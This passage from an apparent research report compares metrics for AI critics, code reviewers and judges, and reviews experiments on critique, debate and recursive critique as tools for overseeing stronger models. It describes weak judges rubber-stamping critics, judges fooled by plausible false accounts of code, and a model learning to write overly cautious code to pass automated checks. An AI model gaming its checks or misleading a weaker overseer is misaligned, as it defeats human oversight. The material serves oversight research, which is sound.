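4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has completed four rounds and has 28 critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8).
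5. It chooses the critique with the highest total of reward score plus a length bonus for each highlight.

Here is how the bonus could change the choice between three critiques, using made-up scores:

| Critique | Reward score | Total with a bonus of 0.2 | Total with a bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two highlights | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Four highlights | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.7 |
| Five highlights | 0.3 | 1.3 | **2.8** |

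The researchers tried four bonus levels, which produced critiques averaging two to five highlights, and their main results use the level that averaged four. The four levels formed a curve when the researchers plotted the critiques' comprehensiveness against their number of spurious claims. Larger bonuses produced more comprehensive critiques but also more hallucinated flaws and nitpicks. The researchers could move along this curve without retraining.

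Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments produced more comprehensive critiques than a model did at a similar rate of spurious claims. Reducing the length bonus also removes bad comments, but it removes more of the good ones than the contractors' editing does.

Without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive, so neither was better on both measures. ChatGPT had also received more training. CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT whose training was closer to its own.

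The curve shows which combinations of precision and recall are possible. Choosing one requires knowing how much a missed bug matters compared with a false claim. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best.

### One score for precision and recall

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F-score. It has a weight, β, which sets how many times as important recall is as precision. If each true claim names a different flaw, the score is:

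F-score = (1 + β²) × true claims ÷ (β² × flaws + all claims)

The most common version, F1, uses β = 1 and gives both equal importance. F2 and F3 favour recall, while F0.5 favours precision.

The terse and thorough critics from the earlier model show how much the weight matters. In 100 answers, half of them flawed, 30 of the terse critic's 50 claims are true, as are 45 of the thorough critic's 245. The terse critic's F1 is 2 × 30 ÷ (50 + 50), or 0.60, and the thorough critic's is 2 × 45 ÷ (50 + 245), or 0.31. These are the results for other weights:

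| Measure | Terse critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| Precision | **0.60** | 0.18 |
| F1 | **0.60** | 0.31 |
| F2 | **0.60** | 0.51 |
| F3 | 0.60 | **0.65** |

The thorough critic ranks first once β reaches about 2.6. The critics' results don't show whether β should be above or below that value. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) points out that the weight has to come from considerations outside the data.

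### Real rankings that depend on the weight

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compares 15 security scanners on 26 small Python applications that contain deliberate vulnerabilities, mostly for teaching. Kolega.Dev, the authors' own product, ranks first under F3, their main measure, but sixth under F1, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads.

They argue for F3 because an attacker needs only one undetected flaw, while a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. This is a reasonable argument for high-risk software, but the choice also favours their product. They disclose the conflict of interest, report F1 and F2 as well, and have published their data so others can rescore it.

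The weight also matters in a comparison by Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCodeReview*. They ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in two code-review systems, their own OpenCodeReview and Anthropic's Claude Code. They used the 1,505 confirmed issues in AACR-Bench as the reference list. OpenCodeReview made 889 comments and found 301 of the issues, while Claude Code made 5,980 comments and found 435. OpenCodeReview wins under F1, the measure Li and colleagues used, and it would also win under F2. Claude Code would be slightly ahead under F3:

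| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*RealVuln*) | 50% | 79% | **61** | 52 |
| Kolega.Dev (*RealVuln*) | 81% | 39% | 52 | **73** |
| OpenCodeReview (AACR-Bench) | 20% | 34% | **25** | 21 |
| Claude Code (AACR-Bench) | 29% | 7% | 12 | **22** |

Less extreme weights can also reorder a whole table. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) ranks 11 commercial review tools by what developers did after a review. A suggestion counts as correct if the developer then addressed the problem it raised. Recall is the share of addressed problems that the tool had pointed out.

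When β goes from 0.5 to 2, CodeRabbit rises from eighth to first and Greptile falls from second to seventh. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Two of the benchmark's authors work for companies whose review tools it evaluates, and one of those companies is Greptile.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues use F1 by default because precision alone would favor tools that report very few issues, and recall alone would favor tools that report too many. But F1 rankings may not hold on another test. The team also tested 11 of the tools on a fixed set of 50 code changes with expert-written lists of issues. Precision rankings on the two tests had a correlation of 0.69, while F1 rankings had a correlation of −0.05, so a tool's F1 rank on one test was almost useless for predicting its rank on the other.

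### The price hidden in an F-score

Every F-score implies a price for finding one more flaw, measured in false claims. If a critic with score F starts saying more, its score rises only if the number of new false claims per additional flaw is below this limit:

limit = (1 + β²) ÷ F − 1

The terse critic scores 0.60, so its limit is 2.3 false claims per additional flaw under F1, 7.3 under F2 and 15.7 under F3. The thorough critic names 15 more flaws and makes 180 more false claims, or 12 per additional flaw, so it ranks higher than the terse critic under F3 and lower under F1 and F2.

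The limit is higher for critics with lower scores. OpenCodeReview's F3 is 0.21, so another system could make up to 47 more false comments for each additional issue it finds and still overtake it. Claude Code made about 37, if every comment that matched nothing on the list was wrong. This is a strange property for a measure of usefulness, since developers are unlikely to tolerate more false alarms because a tool has a low score.

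### Base rates and silent critics

Precision also depends on the share of answers that are flawed, so it can change even when the critic doesn't. If only 10% are flawed, the terse critic makes 6 true claims and 20 false ones per 100 answers, and its precision drops from 0.60 to 0.23. The thorough critic makes 9 true claims and 200 false ones, and its precision drops from 0.18 to 0.04. The terse critic now also scores higher on F3, at 0.52 against 0.30.

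*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) gives formulas for how the base rate affects the scores of classifiers that sort items into two groups. Recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same as the base rate changes, but precision and every F-score change. Researchers can use the formulas to convert results to a common base rate before comparing them.

A conversion like this could matter for *RealVuln*, whose applications contain 676 known vulnerabilities in about 20,000 lines of code, or roughly one every 30 lines. If vulnerabilities were ten times rarer but each scanner's recall and number of false alarms stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would lead Kolega.Dev by about 46 to 36 under F3. The scanners might behave differently on ordinary code, but the published ranking depends on how many vulnerabilities the applications contain.

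Another difficulty is that a critic that makes no claims has no precision, because the formula divides zero by zero. This is rare over a whole test but common for single answers. Using the earlier model with half the answers flawed, the terse critic says nothing about 57% of answers and the thorough critic says nothing about 7%. Experimenters who calculate precision for each answer and then take the average have to decide what to do with these cases:

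| Method | Terse critic's precision | Thorough critic's precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all claims | 60% | 18% |
| Average over answers, leaving out silent reviews | 64% | 21% |
| Average over answers, counting silence as 0% | 27% | 19% |
| Average over answers, counting silence as 100% | 85% | 27% |

The way precision is averaged can also reverse a ranking when every review makes at least one claim. Suppose a critic reviews ten programs and makes one true claim about each of the first nine and 21 false claims about the tenth. Its precision is 90% averaged by program but 30% averaged by claim. A second critic that makes one true and one false claim about every program scores 50% both ways. The first critic is better for someone who wants most reviews to be reliable, but someone who has to read every claim would be better off with the second.

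Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues average over code changes, while Pellew and Raza pool all the findings. When a scanner crashed or ran out of time and produced no output for an application, Pellew and Raza's main method counts every vulnerability in that application as missed. Another of their methods leaves the application out. The main method lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which completed only 19 of the 26 applications.

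### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues trained a code reviewer for daily use by OpenAI's own engineers, as part of the company's Codex coding models. They deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, arguing that safety tools often fail because they are too slow or noisy for people to keep using. High recall in tests does not prevent bugs if developers turn the reviewer off.

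Their goal is for each comment to be worth more than it costs. They express its expected value as:

chance it is correct × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth making if this is above zero. Rearranging gives the minimum chance of being correct:

minimum chance = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

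Suppose a comment takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes, for example by distracting the developer. A comment about a bug that would take two hours to fix later is worth making if it has at least a 15% chance of being correct. A comment about a typo that would waste five minutes is not worth making even if it is certain to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar point about typos in the comments of someone's personal research notebook.

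The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to edit the code. For changes written by people, 53% of comments led to an edit. These edit rates are related to precision but not the same, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. In *CodeReviewBench*, developers tended to act more on suggestions from the tools whose comments experts more often judged accurate, which is some evidence that developers' actions are a reasonable guide to precision.

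The figures do not show how many bugs were in the 64% of changes that received no comments. Trębacz and colleagues did measure recall, but on issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of these even with a small computing budget, and a larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that the test can't be used to check whether any new issues the reviewer raises are real.

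They also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. This mistake becomes more dangerous as recall falls, so users of a reviewer with a high threshold for commenting need to understand that it may have missed flaws even when it leaves no comments.

Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance for checks used in training a model to write code. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. No developer has to read each alarm, and the checks can use extra information about the task, so they don't have to guess what the developer intended. In the formula above, the time spent checking falls almost to zero. If a false alarm is equivalent to losing two minutes and a caught bug still saves two hours, an objection with a 2% chance of being correct is worth raising.

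False alarms can still do harm in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model may learn to write overly cautious code to pass an automated check. They therefore treat reviewing code for people and checking it during training as separate tasks.

### Comparing critics across settings

Researchers can compare critics over a range of settings by plotting each one's full precision-recall curve. If one curve is higher throughout, that critic is better at every setting, and researchers don't need to agree on how to weight precision against recall. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.1-Codex with GPT-5 came close to this result. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole repository and special supporting software, improved both precision and recall.

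Two common plots for verdicts are the precision-recall curve, which shows precision at each level of recall, and the ROC curve, which shows the share of flawed answers a judge rejects against the share of sound answers it rejects. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved that if one judge's curve dominates another's on either plot, it also dominates on the other. The proof applies to a fixed set of items, such as answers or a list of proposed errors, so it does not apply directly to free-form critiques, which have no fixed list of possible false claims.

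Davis and Goadrich also warn against drawing straight lines between points on a precision-recall plot. If an overseer used the terse critic for half the answers and the thorough critic for the other half, recall would be 75%, midway between the two critics' values. Precision would be 25%, below the midpoint of 39%, because the thorough critic would make most of the claims.

Plotting a full precision-recall curve is expensive when people have to grade every claim, and it requires each critic to have an adjustable setting. Most published comparisons have only one point per system, but some systems still beat others on both measures. In *CodeReviewBench*, the tool Cubic has higher precision and recall than eight of the other ten tools, so it ranks above those eight for any β. Each tool reviewed different code, though, so Cubic may have had easier cases.

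The Pareto frontier consists of the systems that no other system beats on both measures. A small difference can put a system on the frontier. Pereira and colleagues found two such systems among nine, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, both of which went back over their own reviews. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of known defects and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%, a difference of about one defect in 174, but GPT-5-mini's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower. Unless the difference in defects found is more than chance, GPT-5.2 is the better reviewer. In the same study, going back over a review helped every model find more defects and also raised the share of useful comments, so it improved the reviews rather than trading precision for recall.

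If two curves cross, the comparison needs a limit. Experimenters can fix the false-alarm rate, as Nie and colleagues did when they allowed OSVerify to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, or they can fix how many claims a person will read. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are flawed and a person can read 50 claims in total. The person could read everything the terse critic writes and learn of 30 flaws, but reading 50 of the thorough critic's 245 claims at random would reveal only about 9. With time to read all 245, the person would learn of 45 flaws, and the thorough critic would rank higher.

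A thorough critic could do much better with the smaller budget if it put its most credible claims first. This kind of test therefore rewards a critic for ranking its claims accurately by credibility, which F-scores at a single setting do not. The test assumes that every claim takes about the same effort to read and that the chosen limit suits the critic's users.

Holding the false-alarm rate fixed also requires that a threshold chosen on one set of answers work on the next. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) cites a study in which a standard method for keeping error rates below a limit failed to do so on 14 of 16 transfers between datasets.

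Kwon also points out that a system can raise its precision by deleting doubtful claims, and the precision figure won't show how many of those claims were right. OpenCodeReview has a filter that deletes comments contradicted by the code change. Its instructions favour keeping comments that the filter can't disprove, but Kwon found that it doesn't list or count what it deletes, so users can't check how many real issues they lost.

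The most direct approach is to state how many extra false claims are worth reading to find one more flaw, a number that a software team can discuss, unlike β. The thorough critic is worth using if that number is more than 12. If only 10% of answers are flawed, the threshold rises to 60, because the critic finds just 3 more flaws per 100 answers but still makes 180 more false claims.

However, the harm from missed flaws and false alarms can be hard to estimate. Trębacz describes dismissing the reviewer's comment as wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. One bug may be harmless while another destroys a company's data. Each false alarm may also do more harm as false alarms accumulate.

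Some benchmarks set explicit weights without estimating how much harm each kind of error does. The score in *SWE-PRBench* (2026) includes 0.40 times recall plus 0.25 times precision, minus 0.25 times the share of fabricated comments. Readers can see these weights and disagree with them. But the weights apply to shares rather than counts, so one fabricated comment out of two brings the same penalty as 50 out of 100, even though the 50 would waste far more of a developer's time.

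### Judges have operating points too

A judge can also be more or less ready to reject an answer, and a small change in the instructions may be enough to shift it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4o judged whether programs met their requirements. These are its errors with a simple prompt and with one that also asked for an explanation, on two sets of short programming problems:

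| Problems | Prompt | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Simple | 19 | 184 |
| MBPP | With explanation | 0 | 451 |
| HumanEval | Simple | 4 | 43 |
| HumanEval | With explanation | 0 | 120 |

(The paper calls false acceptances "false positives" and false rejections "false negatives".)

On MBPP, the longer prompt prevented 19 false acceptances but caused 267 more false rejections, or about 14 for each false acceptance prevented. GPT-4o's accuracy fell, but someone who considers a false acceptance 20 times as bad as a false rejection should still prefer the longer prompt. The paper recommends treating the choice of prompt as a way to control a judge's bias, since a more elaborate prompt does not reliably make a judge more accurate.

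Two points per problem set are too few to tell whether the longer prompt only made GPT-4o more willing to reject programs or also made it worse at telling good ones from bad. Experimenters could find out by asking GPT-4o for the probability that each program is correct. They could then apply a range of thresholds to the same answers and draw the judge's whole curve for each prompt.

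## Critique and debate before the same judge

Experimenters can score a critique the way they score a debate, by showing it to a judge and counting the correct verdicts. If the same judge also sees debates about the same answers, experimenters can compare critique and debate directly, without converting flaw recall into judge accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in May 2026, using code and logic problems. In June they added mathematics in a post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

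### Four versions of the same case

One AI, the proposer, writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees, giving reasons. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family accepts or rejects the solution. The proposer and critic can both be right or both be wrong.

The researchers varied how much of this the judge could read:

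- **Answer only:** the proposer's solution.
- **Open consultancy:** the solution and the proposer's further arguments for it, with no critic.
- **One critique:** the solution and the critic's opening statement.
- **Full debate:** the solution, the critic's statement and the rebuttals from both sides.

In the paper, "answer only" is called opening-only consultancy, and "one critique" is called opening-only debate. The judge saw mostly the same solutions in every version, so differences in its verdicts come from the added text.

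The code problems were 976 programming-contest tasks with hidden tests. The logic problems were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Some judges were far weaker than the models they judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

The table gives each judge's macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies sound answers and how well it identifies flawed ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge who guesses scores 0.5 at most.

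| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | **0.906** |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | **0.773** |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | **0.846** | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | **0.791** |
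| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | **0.752** | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | **0.709** | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | **0.750** | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | **0.625** | 0.541 | **0.625** | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy on three of the five code and logic rows in the paper. The post added mathematics, which brought the total to five of eight rows. The researchers found no clear effect on the other three.

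The number of rows on which debate helps depends on what it is compared with. In mathematics, every judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the answer alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 6 points higher than consultancy but no higher than the answer alone, so it only undid the harm from one-sided argument. Debate produced a sizeable gain over the answer alone on four of the eight rows.

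### Fewer flawed answers accepted

The gains in the paper came mostly from the judge accepting fewer flawed answers. Elasky and colleagues put the reduction at 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, but these are shares of all answers, and only 26% to 40% of the answers were flawed. The false acceptance rates, worked out from their published counts, fell much further:

| Judge | Flawed answers accepted after consultancy | Flawed answers accepted after debate |
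|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (logic) | 70% | 47% |

False rejections hardly changed. The judges still accepted many flawed answers after a debate, often because the critic had accepted them too. Claude Opus 4.6, as critic, accepted about half of the flawed answers it read.

Invented objections were rarer, with critics wrongly rejecting a sound answer in 1% to 2% of the logic cases and 3% to 11% of the code cases. The researchers suggest that a false account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to a judge who can't run it, whereas a false rule for a puzzle usually conflicts with one of the examples.

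Debate also gave the judge more text than answer-only judging did, and that text took more AI work to produce. To test whether extra work alone would help, the researchers had two independent consultants each write and defend solutions to the code problems. The Qwen3.5-35B judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller Qwen3-4B judge got worse.

### One critique gave almost all the benefit

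The rebuttals added very little. A single critique scored higher than the full debate on four of the eight rows and lower on the other four. On the three rows in the paper where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. For Claude Opus on the logic puzzles, the researchers estimate that one critique and a verdict cost $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for a full debate. They therefore suggest a simple procedure for labelling answers: generate an answer, have an independent critic check it once, and show the judge both the answer and the critique.

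This is the most direct comparison of critique and debate in these experiments, and neither did better. But the models had no training in debate, and they had already given their main reasons in the critic's opening statement. Rebuttals might matter more if the critic's first statement were misleading and the proposer had to correct it.

### Two conditions for a gain

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at telling sound answers from flawed ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. The judge also had to check the critic's objections for itself.

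Every critic was better at checking answers than at writing them, including the critics that didn't help the judge, so this advantage alone was not enough. On the two rows in the paper without a gain, the critic was about as good as the unaided judge, which left the judge little to learn from it.

In one contest problem, the program had to build a tree of connected points with a given total, where each point contributes the number of points in the branch below it, including itself. The proposer's program tried to build trees for some totals that no tree can have. The critic pointed out that *n* points always give a total of at least 2*n* − 1. The judge worked through this argument, then wrote its own test with three points and a target below the minimum of 5, and saw that the program returned a tree with the wrong total. When the same judge saw only the answer, without the critique, it tried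 the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program.

In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss-20B judge responded with a table of test results that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Flaw recall would count this as a catch even though the verdict was wrong.

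The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and mark whether the judge had done its own checking. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3.5-35B did so in at least 94% of its correct verdicts either way. No person checked Claude's markings, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

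The June post casts some doubt on how carefully even the better judges checked. It compares each judge's recall when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong:

| Judge | Judge's recall when the critic was right | Judge's recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

The researchers do not define recall for this table, but the pattern is clear enough. The largest drop, 41 points, belongs to Qwen3.5-35B, which seemed to do its own checking nearly every time. The researchers conclude that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view much of the time. Some of the drop also occurs because problems that fool a critic are usually harder for the judge too. For the same reason, the researchers warn against comparing one judge's row with another's.

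The paper tests only five combinations, and both conditions fail on the same two, so the experiment can't show whether each condition matters separately. The condition about the critic's skill seems better supported because, where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, as one would expect if the judge had mostly copied the critic.

### A stronger judge gains less

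The size of the gain also depends on the judge and its instructions. The researchers judged the Qwen code debates again with a stronger judge, and with a simpler prompt that no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence:

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Full debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
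| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The gain shrank because the judge did better without a critic, while the scores after a debate barely moved. The original prompt had led the smaller judge to reject correct programs over bugs that didn't exist, so part of debate's 14-point advantage came from a prompt that lowered consultancy's scores. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the safer estimate. With gpt-oss-20B, however, the simpler prompt lowered the scores in all four versions.

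### Accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and Youden's J

All these results are in macro-F1, and commenters on the post argued about that choice. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study of debates between people, asked whether the metric favoured debate.

Four common scores summarise the same four outcomes of a verdict:

accuracy = correct verdicts ÷ all verdicts

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of sound answers accepted + share of flawed answers rejected)

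Youden's J = share of sound answers accepted + share of flawed answers rejected − 1

macro-F1 = ½ × (F1 for sound answers + F1 for flawed answers)

The two F1 scores inside macro-F1 are:

F1 for sound answers = 2 × correct acceptances ÷ (2 × correct acceptances + all errors)

F1 for flawed answers = 2 × correct rejections ÷ (2 × correct rejections + all errors)

"All errors" means false acceptances plus false rejections. Youden's J equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two always rank judges in the same order. J is 0 for any judge who ignores the answers and 1 for a perfect judge.

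Elasky and colleagues avoided plain accuracy because most of the answers were sound and consultancy makes judges agreeable. They gave the example of a judge that always agrees with Claude Opus 4.6, which would be right 60.8% of the time without reading anything. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.378, because it never identifies a flawed answer. (They described the real Claude Opus 4.5 judge as behaving this way after consultancy, but according to the paper's counts it rejected about 30% of the flawed answers.)

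Michael objected that macro-F1 also rewards judges for something other than skill. Imagine two judges who guess at random on a set of answers, half of them sound. One accepts half of the answers and the other accepts 90%. Neither can tell a sound answer from a flawed one, but their macro-F1 scores differ:

| Judge | Sound answers in the set | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
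|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60.8% | 60.8% | 50% | 0.378 | 0 |
| Accepts half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |

Michael gave the last macro-F1 as 0.18, which is too low, but the objection still holds at 0.40. If consultancy makes a judge accept more answers and debate makes it accept fewer, debate can get a higher macro-F1 without helping the judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

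The authors accepted the point and ran two checks. On the Qwen code problems, the judge accepted 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487. The difference in acceptance rates alone would therefore explain about 1 point of debate's 14-point advantage. The authors also recalculated their results with Youden's J, and debate was still significantly better than consultancy on the same five rows.

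Their reply also included the changes in accuracy and balanced accuracy. Here they are for those five rows, in percentage points, beside the changes in macro-F1:

| Task and proposer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +10.8 | +14.0 | +14.0 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 | +10.9 | +13.1 | +15.8 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B | +7.6 | +14.3 | +14.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B | +2.5 | +6.3 | +15.5 |
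| Maths, gpt-oss-120B | +5.0 | +5.8 | +6.4 |

Debate's gain on code for Qwen is 7.6 points in plain accuracy and 14.3 points in balanced accuracy, for the same verdicts. Debate cut the false acceptance rate by about 28 points. About 26% of the answers were flawed, so the cut adds about 7 points to plain accuracy (26% of 28). Balanced accuracy always gives flawed answers half the weight, so the cut adds about 14 points there.

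Michael's worry applies most strongly to the mathematics result for Qwen. Debate raised macro-F1 by 15.5 points, but balanced accuracy by only 6.3 and accuracy by 2.5. The benefit looks about as large as it was for code when measured by macro-F1, but less than half as large when measured by balanced accuracy.

### Choosing among the scores

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using Youden's J or balanced accuracy to choose a judge that will compare AI models. Suppose a judge estimates how often each model gives flawed answers, and the true rates are 30% for one model and 20% for another. The judge will on average measure a difference of J × 10 points, which is 6 points if J is 0.6 and zero if J is 0.

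They give an example from their work at Meta in which 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms. A second judge caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms. The second judge scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%.

In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that would rank models best 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for plain accuracy. The simulation assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses. Collot and colleagues admit this may be false if a judge favours models related to it.

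Balanced accuracy, like F-scores, implicitly weights each kind of error. In the safety example, missing one violation lowers the score as much as 11 false alarms, because sound responses outnumber violations 11 to 1. On the Qwen code problems, one false acceptance lowers it as much as 2.8 false rejections. That may suit someone using verdicts as training rewards, if false acceptances are worse, but nobody chose the ratio, which comes from the mix of answers in the test. Publishing the false acceptance and false rejection rates lets readers apply their own weights.

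### A critic who is free to agree

Michael also objected that the critic did not have to oppose the proposer. In most debate research, one side can win only if the other loses. Here, the critic was instructed to agree with the proposer if the solution was reasonable. Michael wrote that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an AI grader with some extra steps. Michael granted that open consultancy might be a more realistic baseline, but argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial case.

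Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format wasn't adversarial. Zachary Kenton, who led the 2024 study at Google DeepMind, had suggested letting the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy as fair as possible. Elasky's team also described how the format could work as a game. When the critic disagrees, one side gains and the other loses. When the two agree, neither gets a reward, and both are penalized if their answer is wrong. The team plans to test this game and a strictly adversarial one in training.

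Their reply answers the complaint about fairness better than the complaint about relevance. A critic who is free to agree avoids the extra false rejections that Kenton and colleagues saw with an opponent that had to disagree. But debate is meant to work even when one of the AIs is trying to mislead the judge, and this experiment gave the critic no reason to do so. A judge that mostly copies the critic does well only when the critic is honest and skilled.

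Removing the conflict may also suit some judges better than others. Jiang and colleagues found that their cooperative method beat debate only with the weakest judges. They think such judges find it easier to follow two experts working step by step towards agreement than to settle a dispute between them.

### People judging critiques of critiques

All the judges in that experiment were AI models, and Carro and colleagues found that people benefited from debates that barely helped most models. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested critique with people and measured whether these people chose the right answer.

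Recursive critique starts from the idea that checking a critique is easier than writing one. Checking a long proof is hard, for example, but a critique directs attention to the steps that matter. If this holds at every level, people could judge critiques of critiques to oversee work they can't check directly.

Thirty-two university graduates in China answered multiple-choice exam questions, 64 per subject. At the first level, a person answered the question alone. At the second, a different person read two such answers, with their reasoning, then wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the third, someone read both answers and two critiques of them before choosing.

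More people work on each question at each level, so accuracy might rise just from the extra effort. Wen and colleagues therefore compared a critique of critiques with votes that took about the same total effort, either among five people answering alone or among three critics:

| Exam | One person alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among people answering alone | Vote among critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
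| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | **60.9%** | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | **90.6%** | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | **84.4%** | 79.7% | **84.4%** |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | **79.7%** | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service | 69.7% | 84.4% | **85.9%** | 83.6% | 84.9% |

In mathematics, accuracy was 24 points higher with a critique of critiques than with one person working alone. A vote among critics would have gained 20 of those points. In the other subjects, the critique of critiques beat a vote among critics by 0 to 3 points, or about two questions at most, since each question is worth 1.6 points. Critique clearly helped people here, but there is only weak evidence that adding levels of critique works better than adding voters.

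Wen and colleagues then replaced the written material with work by AI models, on harder questions that the models answered better than the participants did. These are the results with Qwen2.5-72B:

| What people read | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 43.8% | 34.4% |
| Two AI answers | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Two AI answers and two AI critiques | 70.3% | 64.1% |
| All of these and two AI critiques of the critiques | 65.6% | 71.9% |

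Reading the AI's answers greatly improved people's accuracy. Further critiques raised or lowered it by a few questions, with no consistent trend. The AI's answers were right 63% of the time in mathematics and 66% in English, so most of the improvement could come from people adopting them. People beat the AI answers they read by about 5 points in mathematics and 2 in English, which suggests they added some judgment of their own.

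AI models were worse in the critic's role. When Qwen2.5-14B read one right and one wrong answer, it picked the right one 56% of the time. It was right 98% of the time when both answers were right and 1% of the time when both were wrong. Like the judges that copied their critics, it could do little more than repeat what it had read.

This experiment scores even the critiques only on whether the critic chooses the right option, regardless of what the critique says about the other answers. The accuracy figures therefore do not measure how many real errors the critics named.

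### Which flaws were named

Using the same judge for critique and debate makes the verdicts comparable, but the verdicts still don't show whether anyone identified the flaw. Elasky and colleagues saw this problem in early trials with mathematics. In one, the proposer assumed without proof that a certain sequence was the extreme case, and the critic accepted the assumption. The final answer happened to be correct, so accepting it counted as a success even though nobody had checked the step it depended on. Elasky and colleagues therefore left mathematics out of their main results. The mathematics results in the June post have the same weakness because they also rely on final answers.

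To measure both flaw-detection recall and judge accuracy, experimenters need answers whose flaws experts have already marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five such collections, covering medicine; mathematics and other technical subjects; science; programming; and a mix of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Most items have both a label for whether the solution or argument is sound and an expert's account of what is wrong with it.

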